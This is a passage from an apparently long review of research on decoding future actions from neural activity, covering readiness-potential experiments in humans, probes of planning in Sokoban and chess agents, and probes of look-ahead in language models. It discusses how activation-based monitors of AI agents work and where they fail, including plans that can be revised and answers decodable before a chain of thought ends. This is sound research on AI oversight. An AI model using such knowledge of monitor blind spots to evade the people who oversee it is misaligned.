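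Schurger (2018) revised the model in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*. The original version used noise that was uncorrelated over time, whereas noise in real brains is correlated over long periods. The signal's meaning and its role in starting actions were still contested in 2025, according to *Probing for intentions*, which concluded that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move.

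The build-up seems to contain little information about which action is coming. Jeay Bizot (2023) reports EEG experiments in which people spontaneously decided what to do or whether to do it. The build-up began a second or more before the button press, but a classifier could not predict what people would choose to do until very close to the movement.

### Choosing where $1,000 goes

Libet's participants chose when to move their wrists, and nothing depended on their choice. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared arbitrary choices like this with ones that had consequences. They showed 18 people pairs of non-profit organisations and asked them to press a left or right key as soon as they had decided. In some blocks, participants chose which organisation should get a $1,000 donation. In others, both organisations got $500 whichever key the participant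 pressed. The screen and the hand movements were the same in both cases.

Participants had rated the organisations beforehand. When the donation depended on their choice, they picked the one they had rated higher 91% of the time and took 2.3 seconds on average. When the donation did not depend on their choice, they picked the higher-rated one 52% of the time and took 1 second. They evidently weighed up the organisations in the first case and hardly did so in the second.

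A clear readiness potential came before the arbitrary choices, but the signal before the deliberate ones was not significantly different from zero. Individually, 14 participants showed a significant fall in voltage over the last second before their arbitrary choices, while only 5 did before their deliberate ones.

Deliberate choices were slower, which could have blurred the signal, so Maoz and colleagues compared each person's faster deliberate choices with their slower arbitrary ones. This narrowed the gap in average time to 0.23 seconds, but the readiness potential still differed. The hand-specific signal, the lateralised readiness potential, did not differ between the two kinds of choice, so people apparently prepared the hand movement in much the same way for both.

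Showing that a signal is absent is harder than showing that it is weaker. The first statistical test for absence was inconclusive. When the researchers measured the voltage against a baseline closer to the movement, the data were about three times as likely if there was no readiness potential as if there was one. That is moderate evidence from only 18 people, so "much weaker" is a safer description than "absent".

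Maoz and colleagues explain the result by extending the accumulator model. In their version, deliberate choices are determined by a process that compares how much the person values each option. Arbitrary choices are determined by another process, which accumulates noise in or near the supplementary motor area, under the electrode that records the readiness potential. If they are right, a decoder that depends on the readiness potential might work well in Libet's task but fail on most decisions anyone would want to predict.

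The deliberate choices were still much easier to predict than the arbitrary ones. In the deliberate trials, participants chose the organisation they had rated higher 91% of the time, so someone with their ratings could have predicted most of these choices before the trial started, without electrodes.

### The last moment to stop

*The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people can stop a movement once its readiness potential has begun. They should be unable to if the potential marks a decision that leads automatically to movement. Participants earned points by pressing a button, while a computer detected their readiness potentials in real time and issued stop signals intended to catch them out. According to the abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Do We Have Free Will?*, people could still cancel the movement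 after the readiness potential had begun if the stop signal came more than 200 milliseconds before the movement.

Noticing the stop signal and reacting to it must take up some of those 200 milliseconds, so the brain may commit later than the figure suggests. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review that covers the experiment, says the limit probably varies from trial to trial and that it may be impossible to tell in a single trial whether the person has passed it. The review therefore advises against using such a detector to trigger critical actions, since the person would lose the chance to reconsider.

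The limit may depend on the strength of motor activity as well as on timing. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* (2024) describes movements that people stopped after their muscles had become active. In that account, a movement becomes inevitable only when activity in the motor system exceeds a certain level.

People can cancel a movement after the readiness potential begins, so the potential does not lead inevitably to movement. But this doesn't establish when the decision happens. It fits both Libet's idea of a conscious veto and the accumulator model, in which there is nothing to veto yet because the accumulated activity has not reached the threshold. The veto may also have precursors. In *There Is No Free Won't*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) let people choose whether to press a key at once or hold back briefly, and found that earlier brain activity predicted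 the decision to hold back.

### Four tests for any decoder

These problems can affect any decoder, including one that reads an AI agent's activations, and each suggests a test.

1. Compare the decoder with history alone. Train a second predictor on past actions and anything else an outside observer could see, and score both on the same cases. This second predictor is called an observable baseline. Then add the recorded activity to it. If accuracy doesn't improve, there is no evidence that the recording provides anything an observer lacked.
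2. Include cases where nothing followed. Run the decoder forwards through whole recordings and count the false alarms. If the "no action" examples all come from earlier in trials that ended with an action, the decoder may only be learning how much time is left.
3. Test decisions that matter. A decoder trained on arbitrary choices needs a separate test on choices with consequences. The observable baseline needs updating too, because known preferences can make those choices easy to predict from outside.
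4. Ask whether the predicted action can still change. After the decoder makes its prediction, interrupt the action or provide a good reason to do something else. If the action often changes, the decoder has detected a tendency rather than a final commitment. Such a decoder may be the more useful one for preventing harm. Someone who needs 200 milliseconds to stop gains nothing from a perfect prediction that arrives 100 milliseconds before the movement.

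## How many moves ahead can game-playing agents be decoded?

Game-playing agents are easier to study than brains because researchers can record every number the network computes, replay the same position as often as they like, and change an activation to see whether the next move changes. Most work on decoding agents' future moves uses Sokoban or chess.

In Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid, usually with an 8×8 area inside the walls. It can step up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it. It can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level impossible to solve. The agent sees the whole board and the rules involve no chance, so what happens next depends only on its choices.

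### Four agents, five actions

Chung and colleagues compared four Sokoban agents that differ in how much they plan. MuZero has a world model, a network that predicts how the board will change after each action. Before every real move, it tries out sequences of moves in this model, then takes the action it tried most often. Thinker also has a world model but learns how to use it, whereas MuZero follows a search procedure that people designed.

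DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) has no world model, but it carries a memory from step to step and runs its three layers three times before each action. Each run is called a tick. DRC solves more levels when it gets extra ticks before its first move, so researchers suspected that it plans within its activations. The version of IMPALA that Chung and colleagues built has neither a world model nor a memory and shows no sign of planning.

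The researchers trained each agent on 25 million moves, then trained predictors on up to 50,000 further moves and tested them on 10,000. The agents always took the action they rated highest, so randomness did not limit the predictions. The predictors saw the board and the current action, with or without part of the agent's internal state: the sequence of moves MuZero's search visited most, all of Thinker's simulated sequences, DRC's memory at every tick, or IMPALA's last convolutional layer.

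Using MuZero's internal state raised the share of fully correct five-action predictions from 40% to 87%. If errors were independent, this would mean that accuracy on each action rose from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's score improved by a similar amount. The paper reports moderate improvements for DRC and IMPALA, but Chung and colleagues' slides for it describe IMPALA's gain as minimal.

MuZero's high score is unsurprising because its search produces an explicit list of moves. The predictor mostly has to learn when MuZero will depart from that list, which happens because MuZero searches again at every step and the new search may select a different move.

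The gains for DRC and IMPALA are harder to interpret because their activations might contain a plan or might just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw image. If IMPALA doesn't plan, its gain can hardly come from a plan, so the second explanation probably accounts for at least some of the improvement.

The differences between the agents were larger in the test with the randomly chosen blue tile. The simulated moves of MuZero and Thinker made this prediction much easier, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not. One reason is that the researchers had trained the world models to reproduce the whole board, including details that don't affect the reward. With IMPALA, predictions improved slightly when the predictor was also given activations from earlier layers, which probably still encoded the tile. Some of the details that later layers drop could matter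 a lot to someone monitoring the agent.

### Simulating the agent instead

A good enough simulator can replace decoding the agent's activations. Chung and colleagues ran DRC and IMPALA for five steps inside a learned world model and gave the predictor the result. Its predictions of the five actions and the blue tile were more accurate than those made from the plans of MuZero and Thinker. The world model was nearly perfect, so the simulated agent did almost exactly what the real one did next.

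The researchers then made the world model less accurate in three experiments. In one, they shrank the model. In another, they made the game ignore 25% of the agent's actions, which the model could not predict. In the third, they displayed the agent up to one square away from its true position.

Action predictions based on simulation generally lost more accuracy than those based on the plans of MuZero and Thinker. MuZero can plan reasonably well with a poor model, as long as the model predicts rewards well. But a simulated agent may encounter boards unlike any it saw in training. In one example, the shrunken model let the agent push a box through a wall. For the blue tile, neither method was consistently better.

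Simulation therefore suits games better than driving, where the model would have to predict what the car's cameras will see.

### Arrows on the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside DRC. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per layer for each square. The researchers therefore trained probes to answer two questions about each square:

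- If the agent steps onto this square again, which direction will it come from?
- If the agent pushes a box off this square, which way will the box go?

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The probe is linear and takes as input only the 32 numbers at the relevant square, so it has just 160 weights.

These tiny probes did far better than similar probes given the raw board. Adding the eight surrounding squares barely improved them, although it helped the raw-board probes a lot. A linear probe can't compute a route across the board from one square, so the network must have computed most of the route already. This is much stronger evidence of a plan than the moderate gains in the five-action test.

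When the researchers drew the probes' answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before it started, the probes became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks.

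### What "50 steps ahead" means

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, measured how far ahead a probe could decode box directions from their own DRC network. On hard levels, the probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. This figure excludes the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming.

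The 50 steps here aren't directly comparable to the five actions in the MuZero experiment, because the probes predict quite different things. Suppose a box is next to a target, and the agent will push it right at step 60, after dealing with the other three boxes. If the probe outputs "right" for the box's square at step 10, that counts as a correct prediction 50 steps ahead. The same output at step 11 counts as a correct prediction 49 steps ahead, and so on until the push.

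The probe predicts the direction of the next push from a particular square, but not when that push will happen or what the agent will be doing at step 59.

This is an easier target for several reasons. Walls rule out many directions, since a box against a wall can only slide along it. The order of the pushes matters only if two boxes pass through the same square. The 90% figure also covers only pushes that happened, so predicting a push that never happens doesn't reduce it.

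The F1 score does account for such false alarms, because it is high only if a probe finds most of the real cases and reports few false ones. It was 86.4% for box directions over all distances. For the agent's own direction it was only 72.3%, perhaps because the agent can often reach its next push by several equally short routes.

The median solution to an ordinary training level is 30 steps long, so a horizon of 50 steps can cover a whole level. The decoder shows where the moves in the solution will happen, but not when. An operator could therefore learn that a box is going to cross a particular square, but not how long there is to stop it.

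### How the network stores the plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the plan can be read without a probe. DRC's memory has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected all of them by hand and concluded that 59 represent future movements. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

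To check this, they erased the information these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, so the network had to recompute that information from the current board. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%.

Short-term channels predict movements up to about 10 steps ahead with a high AUC, and long-term channels predict movements from that point to the end of the level. A third group predicts only the next action.

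The long-term channels are useful when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The second box's direction stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then moves to a short-term one. Someone who recorded only the short-term channels would have concluded that this network plans about 10 steps ahead.

The network builds its routes with simple local rules. It first marks squares next to the boxes and targets. At each tick, it extends these marks by a few squares, more readily in a straight line than around a corner. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. If a box has two possible routes, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately.

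### Changing the plan

To test whether DRC uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They used the probe's weights to edit the activations, marking squares on the short route as "never" and pointing the agent or box towards the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed the box the long way in 80.6%. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

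In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test, trying interventions on hard levels from a standard collection. The table shows how often the interventions changed the agent's behaviour as intended. The agent tended not to follow edits that would have trapped a box, so the last column counts an intervention as successful if any of the possible alternatives worked.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average success | Success with any alternative |
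|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but using it to edit the activations has even less effect. In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels directly and succeeded in 86.3% of cases for boxes and 53.2% for the agent. They concluded that the earlier probes had also given weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

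In most cases, the agent formed a better plan and followed it once the researchers stopped editing its activations. The plan influences what DRC does next, but DRC can still revise it, so decoding a route does not mean that the agent is committed to it.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with explicit search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens. Unlike DRC, it has no memory, so it has to do any looking ahead in a single pass and start again after every move.

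The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning line of play. They kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not, because these were the most likely to require looking ahead. The first move in a line is the one the network is about to play, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the network's follow-up.

Their probe finds the square that the third move goes to by comparing pairs of squares. If t₁ is the square the first move goes to, the score for any square y is

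h_yᵀ UᵀV h_(t₁) + c

where h_y and h_(t₁) are the activations at the two squares, and training adjusts the tables of weights U and V and the constant c. The square with the highest score is the prediction. Accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12. On a copy of the network with random weights it was only 15%, so the probe was not working out the moves by itself.

The network also uses this information to choose its first move. The researchers replaced the activations at the third move's square with activations from a slightly altered board. Doing this in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. They also found a single attention weight that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting this weight to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall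 from 50% to 18%.

The 92% figure applies to puzzles that have one clear solution and that the network solves correctly. In 83% of these puzzles, the first two moves go to the same square, typically because the network sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. That was true of only 47% before the filtering, and the results were weaker for the other puzzles. In a quiet position with several reasonable continuations, the network may not represent any particular third move. An outside observer wouldn't need the probe for the puzzles, since a strong chess engine could find the winning line from the board.

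Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the method to the fifth and seventh moves. The probe was less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh its accuracy was only slightly higher than with a random network. The exception was the opponent's fourth move, which was harder to decode than the network's own fifth.

The horizon also depended on the type of puzzle. Disrupting the activations at the fifth move's square had a strong effect when the opponent had twice in a row captured the piece the network had just moved, but hardly any when the fifth move captured the piece the opponent had just moved.

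Cruz also examined about 600 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves similar probabilities. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely. The network can evidently represent two lines at once, which would be a problem for a decoder that always looks for one.

### Solutions the network finds but doesn't play

Even if a decoder correctly reads the winning line from the network, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move each layer favoured. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output was a different move.

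The study found 8,648 forgotten puzzles using criteria similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. The probe could still identify the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Disrupting the third move's square and the special attention weight had effects similar to those found earlier, so the network still seemed to look ahead.

The network's final choice seems to come from a preference for safe play. The correct solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% of them the network played a quiet move instead. Late layers give more weight to protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

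When the researchers edited the activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, with the same edit, it solved 519 more but failed 129 it had previously solved. A preference for safety is sensible in most chess positions, so it isn't surprising that training produced one.

In solved puzzles, the best line is also the line the network will play, so a probe trained only on them isn't trained to tell the two apart. In a forgotten puzzle, the probe could correctly decode the best third move and still be wrong about what the network will play, since the network won't play the first move that leads to it. In chess, this mistake is easy to catch by checking the first move, which the network outputs immediately. It would be harder to catch if the decoded action were many steps away and the agent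 could change course before then.

### How the agent's design sets the horizon

DRC's memory helps explain why its plans reach so much further than Leela's. DRC can keep a route in memory for the rest of the level and improve it at later steps. Leela's network has to do all its looking ahead within 15 layers, and the seventh move seems to be near its limit. Memory isn't essential for planning, though, since Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without it.

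The decodable horizon also depends on how long the agent has had to plan. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that a four-layer Sokoban network initially had more complete plans than a two-layer one, but the smaller network caught up over the next few steps. Comparing them only at the first step would therefore have exaggerated the difference.

DRC sometimes gains planning time by walking in a circle without touching a box. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues measured an F1 score for box directions of 51% when the agent began such a circle, compared with 68% at similar points when it did not. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The plan is hardest to decode at the start of a level, but DRC tends to put off irreversible pushes while its plan is poor.

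The weights that extend routes also limit how long a plan the network can hold. The researchers adapted DRC to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved boards up to 15×15 but failed on those 16×16 and larger, however much thinking time it had. In their later study, Taufeeque and colleagues lengthened the plans the network could hold, without improving the decoder, by multiplying these weights by 1.4. The network then solved a 40×40 level.

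It is still unknown how many moves ahead MuZero can be decoded. Its plan is explicit and easy to read, but Chung and colleagues tested only five actions, and the agent may replace the plan after any of them.

An agent that sticks to one goal or habit for a long time can be predictable far ahead, even without a detailed plan. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares fruit flies with artificial agents trained to explore in various ways, and tests whether neural activity can predict the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds later. Only two of the exploration methods, DIAYN and NGU, produced agents at least as predictable as the flies. DIAYN agents choose a "skill", meaning a general way of behaving, and keep it for many decisions. A decoder that identifies the current skill may therefore predict a turn several seconds away, even if the agent has not yet computed that turn.

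## How far ahead do language models represent their own text?

Each token a language model generates is a small action. The model selects it from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, cannot revise it, and must continue from it. The model's activations contain information about later tokens, even though standard training scores only the prediction of the next one. How far ahead this information extends depends heavily on whether the decoder is predicting exact words, the subject of a paragraph or the answer to a question.

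### A few tokens from one vector

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to read the next four tokens from the residual-stream vector at a single token of GPT-J-6B, an open 28-layer model. One method was a linear probe. Another was to copy the vector at the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in" into an unrelated prompt and see whether the model then wrote "New York City". Copying worked best when they replaced the unrelated prompt with ten trained vectors that helped the model express what the copied vector contained.

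This method predicted the token after next with about 48% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing from the frequencies of token pairs. Accuracy fell slowly with distance. For names that span several tokens, it was 44% for the token after next, then 42% and 37% for the two after that. Accuracy varied much more with the model's confidence than with distance. For the token after next, it was 26% when GPT-J was least sure of its next token and 95% when it was most sure.

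These figures are somewhat inflated because Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token of the original text. Token-pair frequencies are also a weak observable baseline, since someone who could read the whole text so far would do better.

### Preparation or by-product?

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked why a model's internal state contains information about later tokens. One explanation, which they call pre-caching, is that the model computes something now only because later tokens will need it. The other, breadcrumbs, is that the model computes what it needs for the next token, and this happens to be useful later too.

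Ordinary training allows pre-caching because later tokens can read the activations at earlier ones. Training therefore adjusts the computation at token i to reduce the total error

error at i + error at i+1 + error at i+2 + …

Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models, in which the computation at each token is trained only to help predict the next token. If a myopic model performs as well as an ordinary one, "breadcrumbs" are enough, meaning that the features a model computes to predict the next token also give it what it needs to predict later ones.

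They first built a task where they should not be enough. At each position, a two-layer network receives a random number xₙ and usually just has to repeat it. With probability p, it must instead output

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

Such a small network can't easily compute ten sines at once, but it can easily compute and store one as each number arrives, even though that sine is useless for the current output. With p = 0.01, the ordinary network's error was 0.096 and the myopic network's was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. The ordinary network learned to compute the sines in advance even though each had about a 90% chance of never being needed.

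In small language models such as GPT-2, myopic training reduced performance much less, so most of their look-ahead seems to be breadcrumbs. Pre-caching became more important as models grew and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters (Pythia 2.8B). Probing can't distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs.

### Three targets on twelve tasks

The broadest test of the horizon so far is Tele-Lens, the probe that Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* They applied it along the whole chain of thought on 12 tasks of three types:

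- step-by-step procedures, such as counting digits or following links between points
- maths and logic problems
- questions about general knowledge or a given text

They used Qwen3-32B as released and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning, which made its reasoning shorter and more decisive. They treat the trained model as an upper bound on how much planning to expect.

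The probe takes the residual-stream vector h from one token and one layer and computes

h̃ = GeLU((h + e_δ)A)B

P = softmax(h̃L)

Table A compresses the vector to 256 numbers, GeLU is a simple nonlinear function, and B expands the result to the vector's original size. L, which stays fixed, is the model's final table for turning a vector into token scores. When the target is a later token, e_δ encodes how many tokens ahead to predict. The researchers trained separate probes for each layer and each of three targets: the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning, and the final answer.

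The clearest result for the final answer comes from Parity, a task that asks whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Both models solve it by going through the digits and keeping a running count. The table shows the average probability that the probe assigned to the right answer, where guessing would give 0.50.

| Point in the chain of thought | Task-trained 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
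|---|---|---|
| After counting the third-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| After counting the second-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After counting the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Best point after that | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With one digit left, the running count is already in the text and the last digit is in the question, but the probe still does no better than guessing. One digit later, this kind of probe decodes the answer almost perfectly, so it can evidently handle the form the answer takes by then. In Cycle, where the model has to work out whether two points lie on the same loop, the answer likewise became decodable only once the model had traced a complete path or loop.

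By contrast, the probe's accuracy jumped early in the chain of thought on CSQA and MMLU, two multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense and general knowledge. Xu and colleagues call this signal a rough impression because the decoded answers were correct less often than those Qwen3-32B gave without reasoning. The comparison is a little unfair, since the probe uses only one vector, whereas a model answering directly can use all its layers and every token of the question.

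When the probe was confident within the first five tokens, the researchers stopped the reasoning and had Qwen3-32B answer immediately. This cut the reasoning short on 16.2% of CSQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and no Parity questions, and average accuracy across the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

**Later tokens.** For the task-trained model, the probe's top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy then declined towards the eighth token, but it declined less on Parity and Cycle, where the reasoning follows a formula. Accuracy for Qwen3-32B was much lower on every task.

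Predictions of reasoning length from the start of the chain of thought were unreliable on most tasks. They looked excellent on Parity and on Subsum, a task about adding up numbers from a list, but there the length of the reasoning is roughly proportional to the length of the input, so the probe could predict it from input length alone. In Cycle, the length of the reasoning depends on the path between two points, so this shortcut isn't available, and the predictions were poor. The Parity and Subsum results alone could have been mistaken for evidence that the model plans its whole argument in advance.

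### The same eight tokens, with and without a rhyme

*Where's the Plan?* found a similar limit in ordinary text. The researchers had three models continue 1,000 passages from a large text collection, trained linear probes on the activations, and tested the probes on another 200 passages. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline based only on how common each token was.

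This was a negative control for an experiment on rhyming couplets. The rhyme word that ends the second line comes on average eight tokens after the line break, but a probe at the line break predicted it far better than the eight-token probe predicted ordinary text. The distance is the same, so the difference must come from the task, where the first line determines the sound the second must end with.

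The best-known example of such planning is a couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes the original experiment, by Lindsey and colleagues. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude's second line ended with "like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, Lindsey and colleagues found active features (directions in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit".

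When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude ended the next line with "a powerful habit" instead. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases, often changing the line's structure to lead up to it. In the carrot couplet, the same kind of edit at other tokens had no effect. This is strong evidence that Claude used the rhyme word represented at the line break to compose the line. However, the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because their method missed some.

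Other models often reach the rhyme differently. *Where's the Plan?* tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models by replacing the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with another rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the second line to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. The test used only five pairs of prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, even though a probe could decode the rhyme there. These two models rhyme by attending back to the last word of the first line.

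Nainani and colleagues count a feature as planning, rather than improvisation, only if it promotes a later token and if suppressing it early changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and stops the later token from appearing. They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, which continued it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met the criteria. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the very end of the line, so the model apparently did not select the rhyme until then.

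The same small model did sometimes plan when writing code. In one problem, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which in Python means writing "x[1]" near the end of the line. Eight tokens before the "1", when the model was about to write a comma, features promoting "1" were already active. Suppressing them made the model close the bracket instead, without specifying what to sort by. On similar problems, and even from one token to the next, the model switched between planning and improvising.

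Experiments on more models suggest that very short plans are common and longer ones are rare. *What's the plan?* reports that steering (adding a chosen vector to the activations) can change the rhyme or the answer to a question in many models. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter test, in which a representation must cause both the later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models passed when they wrote "an" instead of "a" because "accountant" was coming. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

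### Paragraphs and whole responses

Decoders can reach hundreds of tokens ahead if they only have to predict general properties of the text. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small neural networks on a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had produced any of its response. The targets were:

- the length of the response
- the number of reasoning steps in a maths solution
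- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether it would rightly agree or disagree with a factual claim

Predictions were better than chance for all six. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, predicted and actual response lengths had a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the decoder put the responses in exactly the right order. On a different set of prompts, the correlation fell to 0.64. The decoders predicted length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it.

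This seems to conflict with Tele-Lens's poor length predictions, but the prompts were very different. Dong and colleagues used general chat requests. A request for an essay leads to a longer reply than a request for a definition, so a decoder could predict length well just by recognising the type of request. Their main results compare the decoder with random guessing, not with a predictor that reads only the prompt. They also leave open whether these representations influence the response.

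They found that decoding accuracy for the story animal and for answer correctness was high at the start of the response, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model first represents the response in outline, then mainly its individual words, and then the response as a whole again. The information may instead persist throughout but change form. They had trained the decoders on activations from the prompt, and a decoder trained on activity from one moment can fail at another, as happens when decoding neural activity in monkeys waiting to reach.

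In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the content of the next paragraph from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the break between two paragraphs. One method copied the activations into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model write. The other used a linear map to convert the activations into a vector that summarises a passage, which a separate program then turned into text.

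For comparison, they also had the model write the paragraph after seeing only its first few tokens. On a measure of similarity in meaning, an empty prompt scored 0.20, the copied activations 0.43, the first five real tokens 0.50 and the linear map 0.55. By this measure, the activations at the paragraph break revealed about as much of the coming text as its first five tokens did.

The decoded text was usually on a related subject but wrong in its details. With the linear map, 76% of decoded paragraphs were at least in a related subject area, compared with 4% for an empty prompt and 51% when the model was given ten real tokens. Only 3% shared moderately detailed content with the real paragraph. Copying the activations raised this to 15% but matched the subject area less often. When the model rewrote the paragraph given the full text, 79% of paragraphs shared that much detail, so most of the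 detail was predictable from the text but not from the activations at the break.

Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to decode an outline of the whole response from the model's internal state as the response began. The outline matched the response's subject at least moderately well in 54% of cases, but its details overlapped even minimally with the response's in only 24%.

In another experiment, Gemma-2-9B wrote paragraphs on two unrelated topics. The researchers copied its activations from individual tokens into an empty prompt and compared the resulting text with the second paragraph. The average similarity was 0.12 for activations from before the paragraph break, 0.48 for those at the break and 0.65 for those after it. They take this as moderate evidence that the model concentrates on one paragraph at a time. But copying activations from the middle of a sentence will mostly make a model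 finish that sentence, so this method could easily miss a topic the model was storing for later.

### Answers that arrive before the reasoning ends

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so an answer that can be decoded at the start is decoded very far ahead. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such answers in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used attention probes, which combine the activations from all the tokens so far and learn how much weight to give each one. Linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance, perhaps because no single token reliably holds the answer. The measured horizon therefore depends partly on how much of the model's internal state the decoder receives.

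For comparison, the researchers interrupted the reasoning and made the model answer immediately. They also used a second language model to classify, from the text so far, whether the reasoning had settled on an answer.

On MMLU questions, the probe predicted the final answer well from the beginning, long before the second model could find it in the text. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe and the second model improved at almost the same rate, so DeepSeek-R1 seems to have worked out the answer as it wrote its reasoning.

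The probe worked well enough to be used to stop reasoning early. On MMLU, stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence cut token use by 50% and also kept 97% of the original accuracy.

But an answer probe might be detecting the option the model is about to mention rather than its final answer. A model comparing several options has to name them, and just before it writes "B", its activations must contain whatever it needs to write "B". Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two by training probes at the same tokens to predict either the option the model was about to mention or the one it would finally choose.

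One experiment probed Qwen3.5-4B on a synthetic reasoning task at the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong option, in cases where it had not yet named the right one. The probe identified the option about to appear with 96.6% accuracy, but the final answer with only 22.1%, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Probing could decode the final answer only when the model was about to write it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the model wrote the answer, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

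Han and colleagues made the same comparison on MMLU questions, using Qwen3-8B and an attention probe, and their results support Boppana and colleagues. The final answer was much easier to decode than the next option the model would mention, and it could be decoded even before the model had referred to any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it wasn't just solving the questions itself. The model, task and probe all differed from the first experiment, and an attempt to find out which difference mattered failed because some of the probes did not train properly.

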